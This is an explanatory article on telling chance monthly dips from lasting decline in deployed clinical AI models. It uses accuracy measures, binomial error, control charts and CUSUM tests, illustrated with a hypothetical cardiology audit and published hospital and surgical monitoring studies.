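# How to tell a chance dip from lasting decline in deployed clinical AI, and how to respond

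## How the accuracy of a deployed clinical model is tracked

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) models to estimate patients' risks, read scans, suggest diagnoses and draft notes. A model is deployed when clinicians see its outputs and use them to care for patients. Developers usually measure a model's accuracy before release, on patients from particular hospitals in particular years. But patients, equipment and clinical practice change, and a model that did well at release may do worse two years later. Hospitals and manufacturers therefore keep comparing the model's outputs with what turned out to be true of the patients, and regularly summarize the comparison as a figure, such as the percentage of correct outputs. Eventually one of these figures falls below the agreed standard, and someone has to decide whether the model has really got worse and whether clinicians should keep using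 it.

### What the models do and how clinicians see the result

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, used 2,203 hospitals' answers to the American Hospital Association's 2025 technology survey to estimate that 81% of US hospitals used some kind of AI. The most common predictive use was risk scores for inpatients, at 70%. This software uses vital signs, test results and other entries in the electronic health record to calculate a number, such as the chance that a patient is developing sepsis. The number may appear beside the patient's name on a ward list, or the record system may show an alert when the number passes a set threshold.

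Image-reading tools, used at 55% of hospitals, mark a suspected bleed or fracture on a scan or move the scan up the radiologist's queue. The most common type of language-model tool, used at 73%, turns a recording of a consultation into a draft note, which the clinician corrects and signs.

The measures below suit models whose output is clearly right or wrong once the facts are known. A drafted note is harder to judge, because every sentence can be true while the note leaves out something important. *AI Monitoring*, an account of work by health-system leaders convened by the US Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), acknowledges that the standard measures carry over poorly to generated text.

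### The measures

Suppose a model screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the condition it looks for. The numbers are invented.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the patient | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Model does not flag the patient | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are correct, here 80 correct flags plus 810 correct decisions not to flag, out of 1,000 patients, or 89%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 80 of 170, or 47%.

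Accuracy is the easiest of the four measures to explain but also the most misleading. A useless model that never flagged anyone would be right about the 900 healthy patients and score 90%, one point better than the model in the table. Accuracy also changes with the mix of patients. If 400 of the 1,000 had the condition, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 86%. Positive predictive value changes even more. With only 20 ill patients in the 1,000, the model would flag 16 of them along with 98 healthy people, so 14% of its flags would be correct.

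All four measures depend on the threshold the hospital sets for flagging a patient. A lower threshold catches more ill patients but also wrongly flags more healthy ones. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not depend on any one threshold, because the curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. For example, if two ill patients score 0.9 and 0.4 and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. The ill patient scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

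The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether the predicted risks are accurate. Calibration is how closely those risks match the rates at which the outcome occurs. If a model gives 200 patients a 10% risk, about 20 of them should go on to have the outcome. If 40 do, the model understates the risk by half, though its AUC may be unchanged. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of how clinical models fare after development, describes a 2022 study by Chi and colleagues in which calibration worsened while the ranking of patients held fairly steady.

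Whether a model appears to perform well can depend on the measure chosen. IHI describes a model that predicted which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Its AUC passed the usual standard, but when the oversight committee asked how often its high-risk flags were correct, most turned out to be wrong. Clinicians soon stop reading alerts if only one or two in ten come true. Yet the literature offers monitoring teams little help in choosing a measure. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, gathered 39 sources on monitoring methods. The AUC, sensitivity, specificity and predictive values came up most often, but few of the sources gave a reason for preferring them.

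### Labels, benchmarks and monitoring periods

Each of these measures needs a label, the confirmed outcome or diagnosis against which a reviewer judges the model's output. Labels are slow and expensive to obtain. A model that predicts readmission within 30 days has no complete label for a patient discharged on 31 March until 30 April, and a suspected tumour has no label until the pathologist reports. Other labels exist only if a hospital pays a specialist to review the case, and some are never obtained, because nobody performs a biopsy on a patient whom both the model and the doctor judged healthy. Hospitals therefore often audit a sample of cases instead of checking every one. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, list stand-ins that people use when the true label is unavailable, such as billing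 codes, or readmission at 30 days in place of the outcome at 90. They warn that these stand-ins add noise and may themselves become outdated. Faulty labels can make a sound model look bad.

A benchmark is the level of performance, fixed in advance, that the model is expected to keep. Dolin and colleagues set out two ways to write one down. Let M₀ be the model's performance before deployment and M₁ its performance now. A team can ask whether the model has slipped too far from its own past, that is, whether

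M₀ − M₁ > τ,

where τ is the largest drop that the team will tolerate on clinical grounds. Or it can ignore the past and ask whether M₁ is below some fixed minimum. The second form is simpler, and it suits a hospital that never had a trustworthy M₀. Many will be in that position. Of the 168 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in 2024, fewer than a fifth came with complete public figures for sensitivity and specificity, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

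In both forms, M₁ is the model's true performance across all the patients it serves. Nobody ever observes M₁, so the team estimates it from the cases it happened to check. The estimate can fall below the benchmark even when M₁ has not, which is the main reason a bad month is hard to interpret.

Each figure covers the cases from one monitoring period. A shorter period gives results sooner, but each figure is based on fewer cases. IHI asks health systems to specify, at a minimum, how often they monitor, which measures they want reported, and which thresholds trigger a formal re-evaluation.

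### Drift is not the same as decline

Labels come late, but a hospital can immediately track data such as its patients' ages, the makes of its scanners and the spread of its laboratory results. It can check these daily for drift, which is a change over time in the patients, the data, the outcomes or the link between them. Drift may or may not lower the model's performance.

A model's inputs can drift without affecting its accuracy. For example, a cardiology clinic might start to see patients who are five years older on average, but the model's accuracy won't change if it works equally well at all ages. El Arab and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Kore and colleagues that found clinically meaningful drift in the data without any obvious fall in overall performance. Accuracy can also fall when the inputs haven't drifted. A new guideline can change which patients receive a diagnosis, even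 though the patients and the data the model uses stay the same. The model becomes less accurate because its predictions still follow the old guideline, and a monitor that tracks only the inputs won't detect the decline.

This is why Dolin and colleagues separate the test for a change in the data from the test for a loss of performance. Andersen and colleagues found 21 sources that described only direct measurement of performance, five that described only indirect signals such as input drift, and 11 that described both. They call the relation between the indirect signals and actual performance highly unpredictable. An alarm on the inputs is a good reason to collect labels, but it can't replace them.

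### Who monitors, and how many do

Hospitals are closest to patients and hold most of the labels. Helsedirektoratet, the Norwegian Directorate of Health, advises them to record where a model's predictions differ from actual outcomes and to re-validate the model periodically on clinical data. It also cites the European Union's AI Act, which will require organisations that use high-risk systems to monitor them.

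In the 2024 round of the American Hospital Association's survey, 79% of the US hospitals that used predictive AI reported some evaluation or monitoring after putting it into use, though a single check shortly after launch would have counted. Only 58% did so for all or most of their models, and another 18% did not know. According to IHI, hospitals rely mostly on manual audits and periodic reviews, and lack ready-made tools for tracking performance continuously or by patient group. Published experience is more limited than the survey figures suggest. Only nine of the 39 sources that Andersen and colleagues collected described methods that anyone had tested or used in a clinic. El Arab and colleagues searched up to February 2026 with stricter criteria and included 18 studies. Few of those monitored a model in live use, and the evidence came mainly from wealthy countries, with an emphasis on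 radiology.

In a scoping review published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2024, Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues examined the public summary documents for 692 AI devices that the FDA had authorised between 1995 and 2023. They found that 62 of the documents (9.0%) contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance. Manufacturers are often said to have a post-deployment surveillance plan for only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools, a figure that comes from this review. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review of heart-ultrasound software, credits the figure to Dolin and colleagues, who took it from Muralidharan's team.

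That finding has been restated too broadly, because a prospective study is only one kind of surveillance plan and a manufacturer may monitor a product without mentioning it in a public summary. The summaries leave out a lot. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers clearances up to July 2023, found that for most devices neither the summary nor any journal article gave the design or timing of the study behind the clearance. The 9% is therefore a fair guide to how little a hospital can learn in advance about a manufacturer's monitoring plans, but a poor guide to how many tools are monitored, and it doesn't cover monitoring that hospitals do themselves.

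Regulators see the least of a device's day-to-day performance. The FDA had authorised more than 1,451 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025 (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*), and it learns of problems largely through reports of individual adverse events. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the reports on AI devices in the FDA's public database and found much of the information missing, inaccurate or vague. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* found that 5.2% of devices had a reported adverse event, but these flaws in the reports make the figure hard to interpret. Adverse event reports can also miss a slow loss of accuracy, because nobody may ever trace a particular patient's harm to the software. A decline may go unnoticed, but if anyone sees it, the hospital's own monitoring team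 will often be the first.

### A bad month in cardiology

In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses a diagnostic support tool in four specialties, including cardiology. The clinician sees the tool's suggested diagnosis before deciding, and the hospital later confirms what the patient had. Each month, the monitoring team audits 100 cases per specialty and counts how often the tool's suggestion matched the confirmed diagnosis. The benchmark, set before the tool went live, is 90% accuracy in every specialty.

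In March the tool is right in 84 of the 100 cardiology cases and in 90 of the 100 cases in each of the other three specialties. Its accuracy across all 400 cases is 88.5%, so a team that looked only at the overall figure would see a dip of 1.5 percentage points and might well dismiss it.

In March, the tool fell six correct answers short in cardiology. It may be as good as before, and the audit may have drawn a harder hundred cases than usual. A temporary disturbance may also have affected results for part of the month. Either of these would make March a single-period anomaly, a poor figure that does not persist. The fault may instead lie in the labels or the audit, with nothing wrong in the tool. The remaining possibility is sustained degradation, in which the tool has become worse at cardiology and will stay worse until someone acts.

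The team can issue an interim caution, a dated notice telling cardiologists how to use the tool more carefully during the investigation. It can switch the tool off in cardiology alone, which is a specialty-specific suspension. Or it can withdraw the tool from all four specialties until it meets stated conditions for its return. Withdrawal would take a sound tool away from every clinician who relies on it if March's low figure was due to chance. But if a lasting decline has begun, waiting for April's figure means cardiologists will treat patients for another month using advice that is worse than they believe. The team has to work out what it can conclude from a single figure of 84% in 100 cases, what further evidence would distinguish between the explanations, and which of the three responses that evidence would justify.

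## Why one bad month may be only chance

A dip that lasts only one month comes either from sampling error, meaning chance in which cases were audited, or from a real but temporary problem. For example, a cardiology clinic might borrow an older ultrasound machine for two weeks, and the tool might do worse on that machine's measurements. Accuracy really does fall for those patients, but it recovers when the clinic gets its own machine back. Either cause can produce the same monthly figure. Sampling error is easier to examine because a team can calculate how large it usually is.

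### How often a sound tool has a month like March

Suppose the tool's true accuracy in cardiology is still exactly 90%, so that each audited case has a 10% chance of being an error. The number of errors in 100 cases then follows the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. The probability of exactly k errors is

P(k) = C(100, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ,

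where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from 100. Ten errors is the most likely result, but it occurs only 13% of the time. Eleven or more errors, enough to put the month below the benchmark, occur 42% of the time. A dashboard that turned red whenever accuracy was below 90% would show red in about five months of the year for a tool that hadn't changed at all.

March's 16 errors are less ordinary. If the tool has not changed, the chance of 16 or more errors in a month is about 4%. That does not mean there is a 4% chance that the tool has not changed, because that chance also depends on how often tools like this one decline.

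The team checks four specialties every month, so it sees 48 figures a year. If the figures are independent and true accuracy stays at 90%, the chance of at least one figure as bad as the one in March is 1 − 0.96⁴⁸, or about 86%. On average, a stable tool would produce about two such figures a year. In March alone, there was a 15% chance that at least one of the four specialties would do this badly.

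These figures assume that the tool's true accuracy equals the benchmark. If it were 92%, the chance of 16 or more errors in a month would be only 0.6%, and the chance of seeing at least one such month in 48 looks would drop to about 25%. Setting the benchmark slightly below the tool's true accuracy therefore produces far fewer false alarms, meaning signals of decline when true performance has not changed, but it also means the team tolerates a small real decline.

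Automatic monitors that check data repeatedly can also raise false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five drift detectors for 30 days on daily batches drawn at random from a fixed dataset on adults' incomes, so any alarm was false. One detector, the population stability index, compares the spread of values in a new batch with the spread in the original data. On average, it raised an alarm on 29 of the 30 days with 100 records a day, but on fewer than two days with 200. The other four detectors averaged three alarm days or fewer even with 50 records a day, so the choice of method mattered as much as the batch size. Singh's data were not clinical, and the detectors tested for drift, not for a loss of accuracy.

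*KAISEN* (2026) tested clinical risk models in 48 simulated monitoring runs, each with 12 periods before the researchers introduced a change. It used a cumulative sum chart (CUSUM), which adds up evidence of decline from one period to the next. At the most sensitive of three settings, 11 of the 48 runs had at least one false alarm before the change. At the least sensitive setting, only 3 did, but the chart detected the change in 38 runs instead of 41.

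The hospital faces the same trade-off. The Bonferroni correction, a common remedy for repeated looks, divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of looks. To keep that risk at 5% for the whole year, the team could allow about 0.1% for each figure, so it would wait for a month with at least 21 errors, an accuracy of 79% or lower, before responding. But if the tool's true accuracy in cardiology had fallen to 84%, only about one month in nine would have that many errors.

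### More cases, smaller margins

The standard error describes how far a figure typically lands from the true value by chance. For a percentage such as accuracy, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the true accuracy and n the number of cases. With p at 90% and n at 100, the standard error is 3 percentage points. About 95% of months fall within two standard errors of the true value, here between 84% and 96%, so March is right at the edge.

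| Audited cases | Standard error (points) | Range of about 95% of results when true accuracy is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 | 81.5% to 98.5% |
| 100 | 3.0 | 84% to 96% |
| 400 | 1.5 | 87% to 93% |
| 1,600 | 0.75 | 88.5% to 91.5% |

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases. The team could reach 400 by pooling the four specialties, though the pooled figure could hide a decline in one of them. It could also wait four months to collect enough cases or pay for a larger audit.

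Rare outcomes make the margin of error much wider than the size of the audit suggests. Sensitivity, for instance, depends only on the patients who have the condition. If ten of the 100 audited patients have it and the tool's true sensitivity is 80%, the standard error is nearly 13 points. Even if its performance doesn't change, the tool will catch all ten in about one month in nine, and six or fewer in about one month in eight.

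A monthly figure based on very few patients may carry almost no information. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* describes a hospital with seven patients, each with a 1.25% risk of an adverse event. In 92% of such groups, no patient has an event. Even if the odds of an event double, 84% of groups still have none.

### Control charts

A control chart plots a measure over time with limits that show how far chance alone usually moves it. Walter Shewhart, who invented the chart in 1924, distinguished common-cause variation, which is the ordinary movement of an undisturbed process, from special-cause variation, which comes from something new acting on the process.

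Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, apply the distinction to a hypothetical model that predicts episodes of low blood pressure. Blood pressure varies naturally, so the model will always make some errors, which are common-cause variation. If the hospital adopts new guidelines for treating low blood pressure, the link between a patient's medication and later blood pressure may change, and any extra errors that result are special-cause variation. Special causes can be isolated, affecting a single observation, or sustained. On a monthly chart, the borrowed ultrasound machine would be an isolated special cause, and sustained degradation would be a sustained one. Feng and colleagues point out that common causes can lower performance too, so a team needs a statistical rule to tell common causes from special ones.

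The individuals chart is a simple version for a process that yields one figure per period. NIST's *Individuals Control Charts*, from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, explains that it gauges ordinary variation by the moving range, the absolute difference between each figure and the one before. Suppose the tool's accuracy in cardiology over the twelve months before March was

91, 88, 92, 90, 86, 91, 93, 89, 88, 91, 89, 92.

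The average accuracy is 90%. The eleven moving ranges, which are the differences between neighbouring months, are 3, 4, 2, 4, 5, 2, 4, 1, 3, 2 and 3 points, and their average is 3. The team multiplies this average by 2.66 to convert it into three standard deviations. The result is 8 points, so the limits are 8 points below and above the average accuracy, at 82% and 98%. March's 84% is within these limits.

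Limits this wide keep false alarms rare. If the figures follow a normal distribution, a figure from an undisturbed process has a 0.27% chance, or one in 370, of falling outside them (Anhøj and Wentzel-Larsen, 2018, *Sense and sensibility*). Hospital managers seldom see such limits, however. In *Considering chance in quality and safety performance measures*, Schmidtke, Poots and colleagues examined 1,488 charts in the board papers of 30 English hospital trusts. Only 88 (6%) gave any indication of the role of chance.

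### A year of blood cultures in Amsterdam

In *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023) used individuals charts to follow a model in a working hospital. The model uses a patient's age, sex, vital signs and routine laboratory results to estimate the chance that a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, will come back positive. Emergency doctors order many cultures that come back negative, and the developers want the model to identify patients who can safely go without one.

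From October 2021 to September 2022, the model ran in the record system of Amsterdam UMC, a university hospital with two sites. The hospital recorded and scored the model's predictions without showing them to clinicians, which is called silent running. The model made predictions for 3,035 visits in which doctors drew a culture, and 13.4% of the cultures were positive.

The monthly AUC averaged 0.78 and ranged from 0.68 to 0.86. No month fell outside the control limits, though someone who saw only the worst and best months might think the model had failed or been repaired. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, also stayed within its limits every month, as did a third measure of how well the model picked out positive cultures. Schinkel and colleagues concluded that performance was stable and the model needed no correction.

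A spread of 0.18 in the AUC may seem too wide for a stable model, but each month had few positive cultures. On average there were 253 visits, about 34 with a positive culture and 219 with a negative one. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error of an AUC from samples of this kind:

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)}.

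Here A is the true AUC, n₁ the number of positive cases and n₀ the number of negative ones. Q₁ is the probability that two randomly chosen positive cases both score higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Q₂ is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than both of two randomly chosen negative ones. If Q₁ and Q₂ are unknown, statisticians commonly use the approximations Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

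For Amsterdam, A is 0.78, Q₁ is 0.639 and Q₂ is 0.684. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.17, 1.02 and 16.39, and their sum divided by 34 × 219 is 0.00236. The standard error is the square root of this, 0.049. The range within two standard errors of 0.78 is about 0.68 to 0.88, which includes every month of the study. The highest and lowest of twelve draws from a normal distribution with that standard error would typically differ by 0.16, close to the 0.18 that the researchers saw, so chance alone is enough to explain the spread.

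The margin of error depends almost entirely on the number of positive cultures. Doubling that number would reduce the standard error from 0.049 to 0.035, while doubling the number of negative cultures would reduce it only to 0.048.

The paper also gives a standard deviation of 0.02 for the AUC, which would suggest much steadier performance but is too low to match the range. Twelve monthly values that run from 0.68 to 0.86 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.038, whatever the other ten values are, so the range is the safer figure to use.

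The study is good evidence that the model did not fail badly, but it can't rule out a moderate decline. For monthly AUC, limits three standard errors from the average would be near 0.63 and 0.93. If the true AUC had dropped to 0.70, only about one month in ten would have had an AUC below the lower limit. The average for the whole year is more reliable, with a standard error of about 0.014, and it agrees with the 0.75 to 0.81 that the developers found in earlier tests. But a yearly average can't show whether the model was slightly better in the autumn than in the following summer.

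The patients changed during the year. The share admitted to hospital fell below its control limits, and 328 patients had COVID-19, which none of the patients in the training data had. Clinicians never saw the model's predictions, so the model could not influence who had a culture. Once clinicians follow its advice, many low-risk patients will have no culture and therefore no label, so the year's result may not hold in use.

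### When the limits hide a decline

A serious objection to control charts is that a team often has to draw the limits from a few noisy months. Suppose the cardiology audit had run for only five months, with accuracies of 91, 88, 76, 90 and 92, and that a passing fault caused the 76. The average is 87.4 and the average moving range is 7.75, so the lower limit is about 67%. Accuracy could fall to 70% and the chart would show nothing unusual. Anhøj and Wentzel-Larsen relay the usual advice to have 20 to 30 points on a chart for the standard rules, because with fewer points the rules miss more real changes. At one point a month, that takes around two years, and Amsterdam had twelve points.

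One suggested fix, from *Calculating Shewhart Limits* in a guide to health-care data, is to remove any moving range (the jump from one month to the next) above a cut-off and recalculate the average once. In the five-month example, the cut-off would be about 25 points and the largest jump is 14, so the fix would change nothing.

The team need not rely on those five months. NIST notes that a chart can use a standard deviation from historical data instead. When the measure is a percentage of correct answers, the team can calculate the limits without any history. For 100 cases, limits three standard errors either side of 90% are 81% and 99%, so a fall to 70% would be obvious. For an AUC, the team can calculate the standard error with the Hanley–McNeil formula.

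That reply deals with limits that are too wide because the early months were unusual, but the formulas cover only sampling error. Real clinics also have ordinary ups and downs, such as a winter with sicker patients, which can push a sound tool outside the calculated limits. Correct limits also miss moderate declines. If the tool's true accuracy in cardiology had fallen to 84%, only about 17% of months would be below 81%, and the team would wait six months on average for the first one. Anhøj and Wentzel-Larsen simulated lasting shifts of two standard deviations, equivalent here to a fall from 90% to 84%, and found that ten points in a row inside the limits made such a shift only about five times less likely. A single month inside the limits, such as March, is therefore very weak evidence against a lasting decline.

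### Why April will probably look better

If the tool has not changed, the best forecast for April is 90%, whatever happened in March. April has a 96% chance of being better than March. This is regression to the mean. *Regression to the mean* (2005) describes it as a tendency for unusually large or small measurements to be followed by ones closer to the average, which makes natural variation look like real change.

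The recovery can mislead a team that has intervened in the meantime. Suppose the hospital retrains its cardiologists in early April and accuracy returns to 90%. The retraining will seem to have worked, even if March was only an unlucky draw. Morton and Torgerson (2003) warn in *Effect of regression to the mean on decision making in health care* that people credit a treatment with an improvement that chance produced. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recommends comparing the results with a control group or with periods when nobody intervened. The cardiology team could look back at its earlier low months. In the twelve-month series above, accuracy rose from 86% in the fifth month to 91% in the sixth without any intervention.

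A better result in April doesn't show that the tool is as accurate as it was before, either. If its true accuracy had fallen to 87%, its measured accuracy would still be higher in April than in March more than three times in four. If its true accuracy had fallen to 84%, this would happen 46% of the time.

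## Telling a lasting decline from a run of bad luck

The cardiology team will learn little more from April's figure alone than it did from March's. It will learn much more from several months combined, because chance ups and downs tend to average out over time, while a lasting decline does not.

### How far accuracy has to fall, and for how long

To identify sustained degradation, a team has to judge both how far performance has fallen and whether the fall persists. Formal definitions sometimes cover only the size of the fall. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) counts a model as degraded when its performance in some period is below its validation result by more than a preset amount. If that amount were 5 percentage points, the tool would count as degraded in March, when its 84% was below the 85% threshold. Yet a stable tool has a month that bad about once every two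 years. The review distinguishes a sudden drop from a gradual, persistent decline, but its formula treats them alike.

Statistical significance doesn't show whether a decline is large enough to matter. Suppose a large hospital network audited 10,000 cardiology cases and found the tool right in 89% of them. The standard error would be only 0.3 points, so chance could hardly explain the shortfall from 90%. But the tool would be giving one more wrong suggestion per hundred patients, and few cardiologists would want to stop using it for that reason. If an audit of 100 cases found a fall of 6 points, a decline that large would matter to patients, but the team couldn't be sure it had happened.

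Dolin and colleagues deal with this by building the tolerated drop into the test. The null hypothesis, which the team keeps unless the data contradict it, is that performance has fallen by no more than the margin τ:

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

The team rejects H₀ only when the observed drop from pre-deployment performance exceeds τ by more than chance would readily explain. Clinicians must set τ, because it depends on how much an extra error harms a patient. If the cardiologists can tolerate a drop of 3 points from the 90% benchmark, the team tests whether true accuracy is below 87%. A tool with exactly 87% accuracy makes 16 or more errors in 22% of months, so March's result would not be at all surprising after a drop the cardiologists can accept, though it would be mildly surprising if accuracy were still 90%.

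The margin increases the number of cases the test needs. Suppose accuracy has fallen to 84%, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall with a test at the 5% significance level. The team needs about 180 cases, or two months of audits, to show that accuracy is below 90%, and about 830 cases, or more than eight months of audits, to show that it is below 87%.

This form of test can't demonstrate sustained performance, although Dolin and colleagues say it is particularly useful for that. As they write it, an audit that was too small would fail to reject H₀ even if the tool had declined. To demonstrate that the tool is still good enough, the team would have to swap the hypotheses by assuming that accuracy has fallen to 87% or lower and requiring the data to refute that. Drug trials use this approach to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. Even 90 correct answers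 in April would fall well short of refuting the assumption, because a tool with 87% accuracy gets 90 or more right in 23% of months.

### Adding up the evidence

The single-month limit of 81% usually misses a fall to 84%. Three months in a row at 84% would each pass, but together they add up to 48 errors in 300 cases, and a stable tool has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of making that many or more.

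The CUSUM, which E. S. Page devised for industry in 1954, carries the evidence forward from month to month. To set one up, the team chooses two error rates to compare. One is the acceptable rate, here 10%, and the other is a rate it would want to know about, say 15%. An error is 1.5 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. A correct answer is 0.85/0.90, or 0.944, times as likely. Multiplying these ratios over all the cases shows how strongly the results favour 15% over 10%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each case gets a score:

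error: ln(0.15/0.10) = +0.405

correct answer: ln(0.85/0.90) = −0.057

March's 16 errors and 84 correct answers score 16 × 0.405 − 84 × 0.057, or 1.69. Since e^1.69 is about 5.4, March's result is about five times as likely at an error rate of 15% as at 10%. An ordinary month with ten errors scores −1.09.

The chart adds each month's score W to its running total S but never lets the total go below zero:

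Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Wₜ)

Without that floor, a long good spell would push the total below zero, and a later decline would have to make up the difference before anyone noticed it. In the twelve months before March, the tool made 120 errors in 1,200 cases, and the scores add up to −13.1. With the floor, the chart stays at zero in every month except the fifth, when 14 errors raise it to 0.76.

Suppose the team investigates when the total reaches 4. The table follows three possible sequels to March.

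| Month | Recovery: errors | Chart | Steady decline: errors | Chart | Uneven decline: errors | Chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 16 | 1.69 | 16 | 1.69 | 16 | 1.69 |
| April | 10 | 0.60 | 16 | 3.37 | 12 | 1.52 |
| May | 10 | 0 | 16 | 5.06, alarm | 15 | 2.75 |
| June | | | | | 14 | 3.51 |
| July | | | | | 16 | 5.19, alarm |

If March was just one bad month, two normal months cancel its effect on the chart. If the tool keeps making 16 errors a month, the chart passes 4 in May. In the uneven decline, April's accuracy of 88% could easily be mistaken for a recovery, and no month comes near the single-month limit, but the chart still raises an alarm in July.

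The chart itself tolerates some decline. A month raises the total only if it has 13 or more errors, so if a tool settles at 88%, the total tends to fall back to zero. The team can control how much decline the chart tolerates by where it sets the higher error rate.

A gradual decline takes longer to detect. If accuracy fell by one point every month and each audit measured it exactly, the alarm would come in the seventh month, when accuracy was already down to 83%. Dolin and colleagues list detecting such declines from limited data as an open problem, particularly within small groups of patients.

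### How long a chart runs between alarms

Any chart that runs for long enough will raise a false alarm. Statisticians therefore describe a chart by its average run length, the average number of updates before it raises an alarm. This average should be high while the tool is sound and low once its performance has declined.

The threshold of 4 guarantees that a sound tool will run for an average of at least e⁴, or about 55, months before a false alarm. While the error rate is still 10%, the multiplied ratios have an expected value of 1 at every step, because the cases that raise them balance the cases that lower them. By Ville's inequality, a quantity that starts at 1, keeps that average and never goes negative has at most a 1 in 55 chance of ever reaching 55. So each time the chart leaves zero, it has at most a 1 in 55 chance of reaching 4 before it returns. A false alarm takes at least 55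 of these starts on average, and each start takes at least a month.

The true average time to a false alarm is probably several times longer than 55 months, because many starts last more than a month and the total usually jumps well past 4 when it crosses. If the average were 55 months, the chance of a false alarm in the first year could be as high as 22%, and a hospital with four such charts would get one about every 14 months. The guarantee is also in updates, so a team that updated the chart after every case would be guaranteed an average of only 55 cases before a false alarm, and would need a simulation to find the real figure.

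The table compares the CUSUM with a limit on single months. The CUSUM's detection times are approximate.

| True accuracy | Average wait for a month below 81% | Average wait for the CUSUM to reach 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 500 months | at least 55 months |
| 87% | 31 months | about 9 months |
| 85% | 9 months | about 4 months |
| 84% | 6 months | about 3 months |

The team can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms or lower it to detect a decline sooner. At a threshold of 3, the steady decline would have set off the alarm in April, but the guarantee would shrink to 20 months. At 5, the alarm would still have come in May, though only just, and the guarantee would grow to 148 months. The better choice depends on how much harm a late alarm does compared with a false one.

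### Heart surgeons, Bristol and Shipman

Doctors used these charts to monitor surgeons long before anyone applied them to AI. Some surgeons take much sicker patients than others, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with factory machines. In *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) changed the scores to allow for these differences between patients. They had records of 6,994 heart operations at one British centre between 1992 and 1998, with 461 deaths within 30 days. They used the first two years of records to estimate each patient's preoperative risk of death, which ranged from 2.5% to 86%.

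Their chart is designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death (the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving). If a patient's estimated risk is p, a death adds ln[2/(1 + p)] to the score and a survival subtracts ln(1 + p). For a patient at the lowest risk, death adds 0.67 and survival subtracts 0.024. For a patient in one of the high-risk groups, death adds 0.26 and survival subtracts 0.43. With a threshold of 4.5, the chart gives a false alarm about once every 9,600 patients on average, or about every nine years at that centre, and takes an average of about 215 patients to detect a doubling of the odds. A chart that added up observed minus expected deaths would take 485 at the same false-alarm rate.

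An unadjusted chart signalled that trainee surgeons, whose death rate was only 2.5%, were doing better than their colleagues. Another signalled that an experienced surgeon was doing worse. Both signals disappeared once the scores were adjusted for the patients' risks, because the trainees had been given the easier operations.

The cardiology audit could mislead in the same way. Suppose the tool normally gets 6% of routine cases and 26% of difficult ones wrong, and a typical audit has 80 routine cases and 20 difficult ones, which gives the usual ten errors. If March's audit happened to include 50 difficult cases, an unchanged tool would make 16 errors on average. On a risk-adjusted chart designed to detect the same size of decline, March would then score about −1.45 instead of +1.69, and the total would stay at zero.

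Such an adjustment is only as accurate as the grading of the cases. Steiner and colleagues note that the standard surgical risk score leaves out some real risk factors because surgeons could inflate them, knowingly or not, and so always appear to beat expectations. An auditor who knows that the tool was wrong may likewise be tempted to call the case difficult, so whoever grades the cases should do it before seeing the tool's answer.

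*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied such a test to past data from two British scandals. The sequential probability ratio test uses the same kind of scores as the CUSUM but has no floor at zero. Crossing its upper boundary leads to the conclusion that performance is poor, and crossing its lower boundary that it is acceptable. For heart surgery on babies at Bristol Royal Infirmary between 1984 and 1995, the test could have raised an alarm once a national register of heart surgery for 1991 came out. For Harold Shipman, a family doctor later convicted of murdering 15 of his patients, it could have raised one in 1985 or not until 1997, depending on the data source and the doctors he was compared with.

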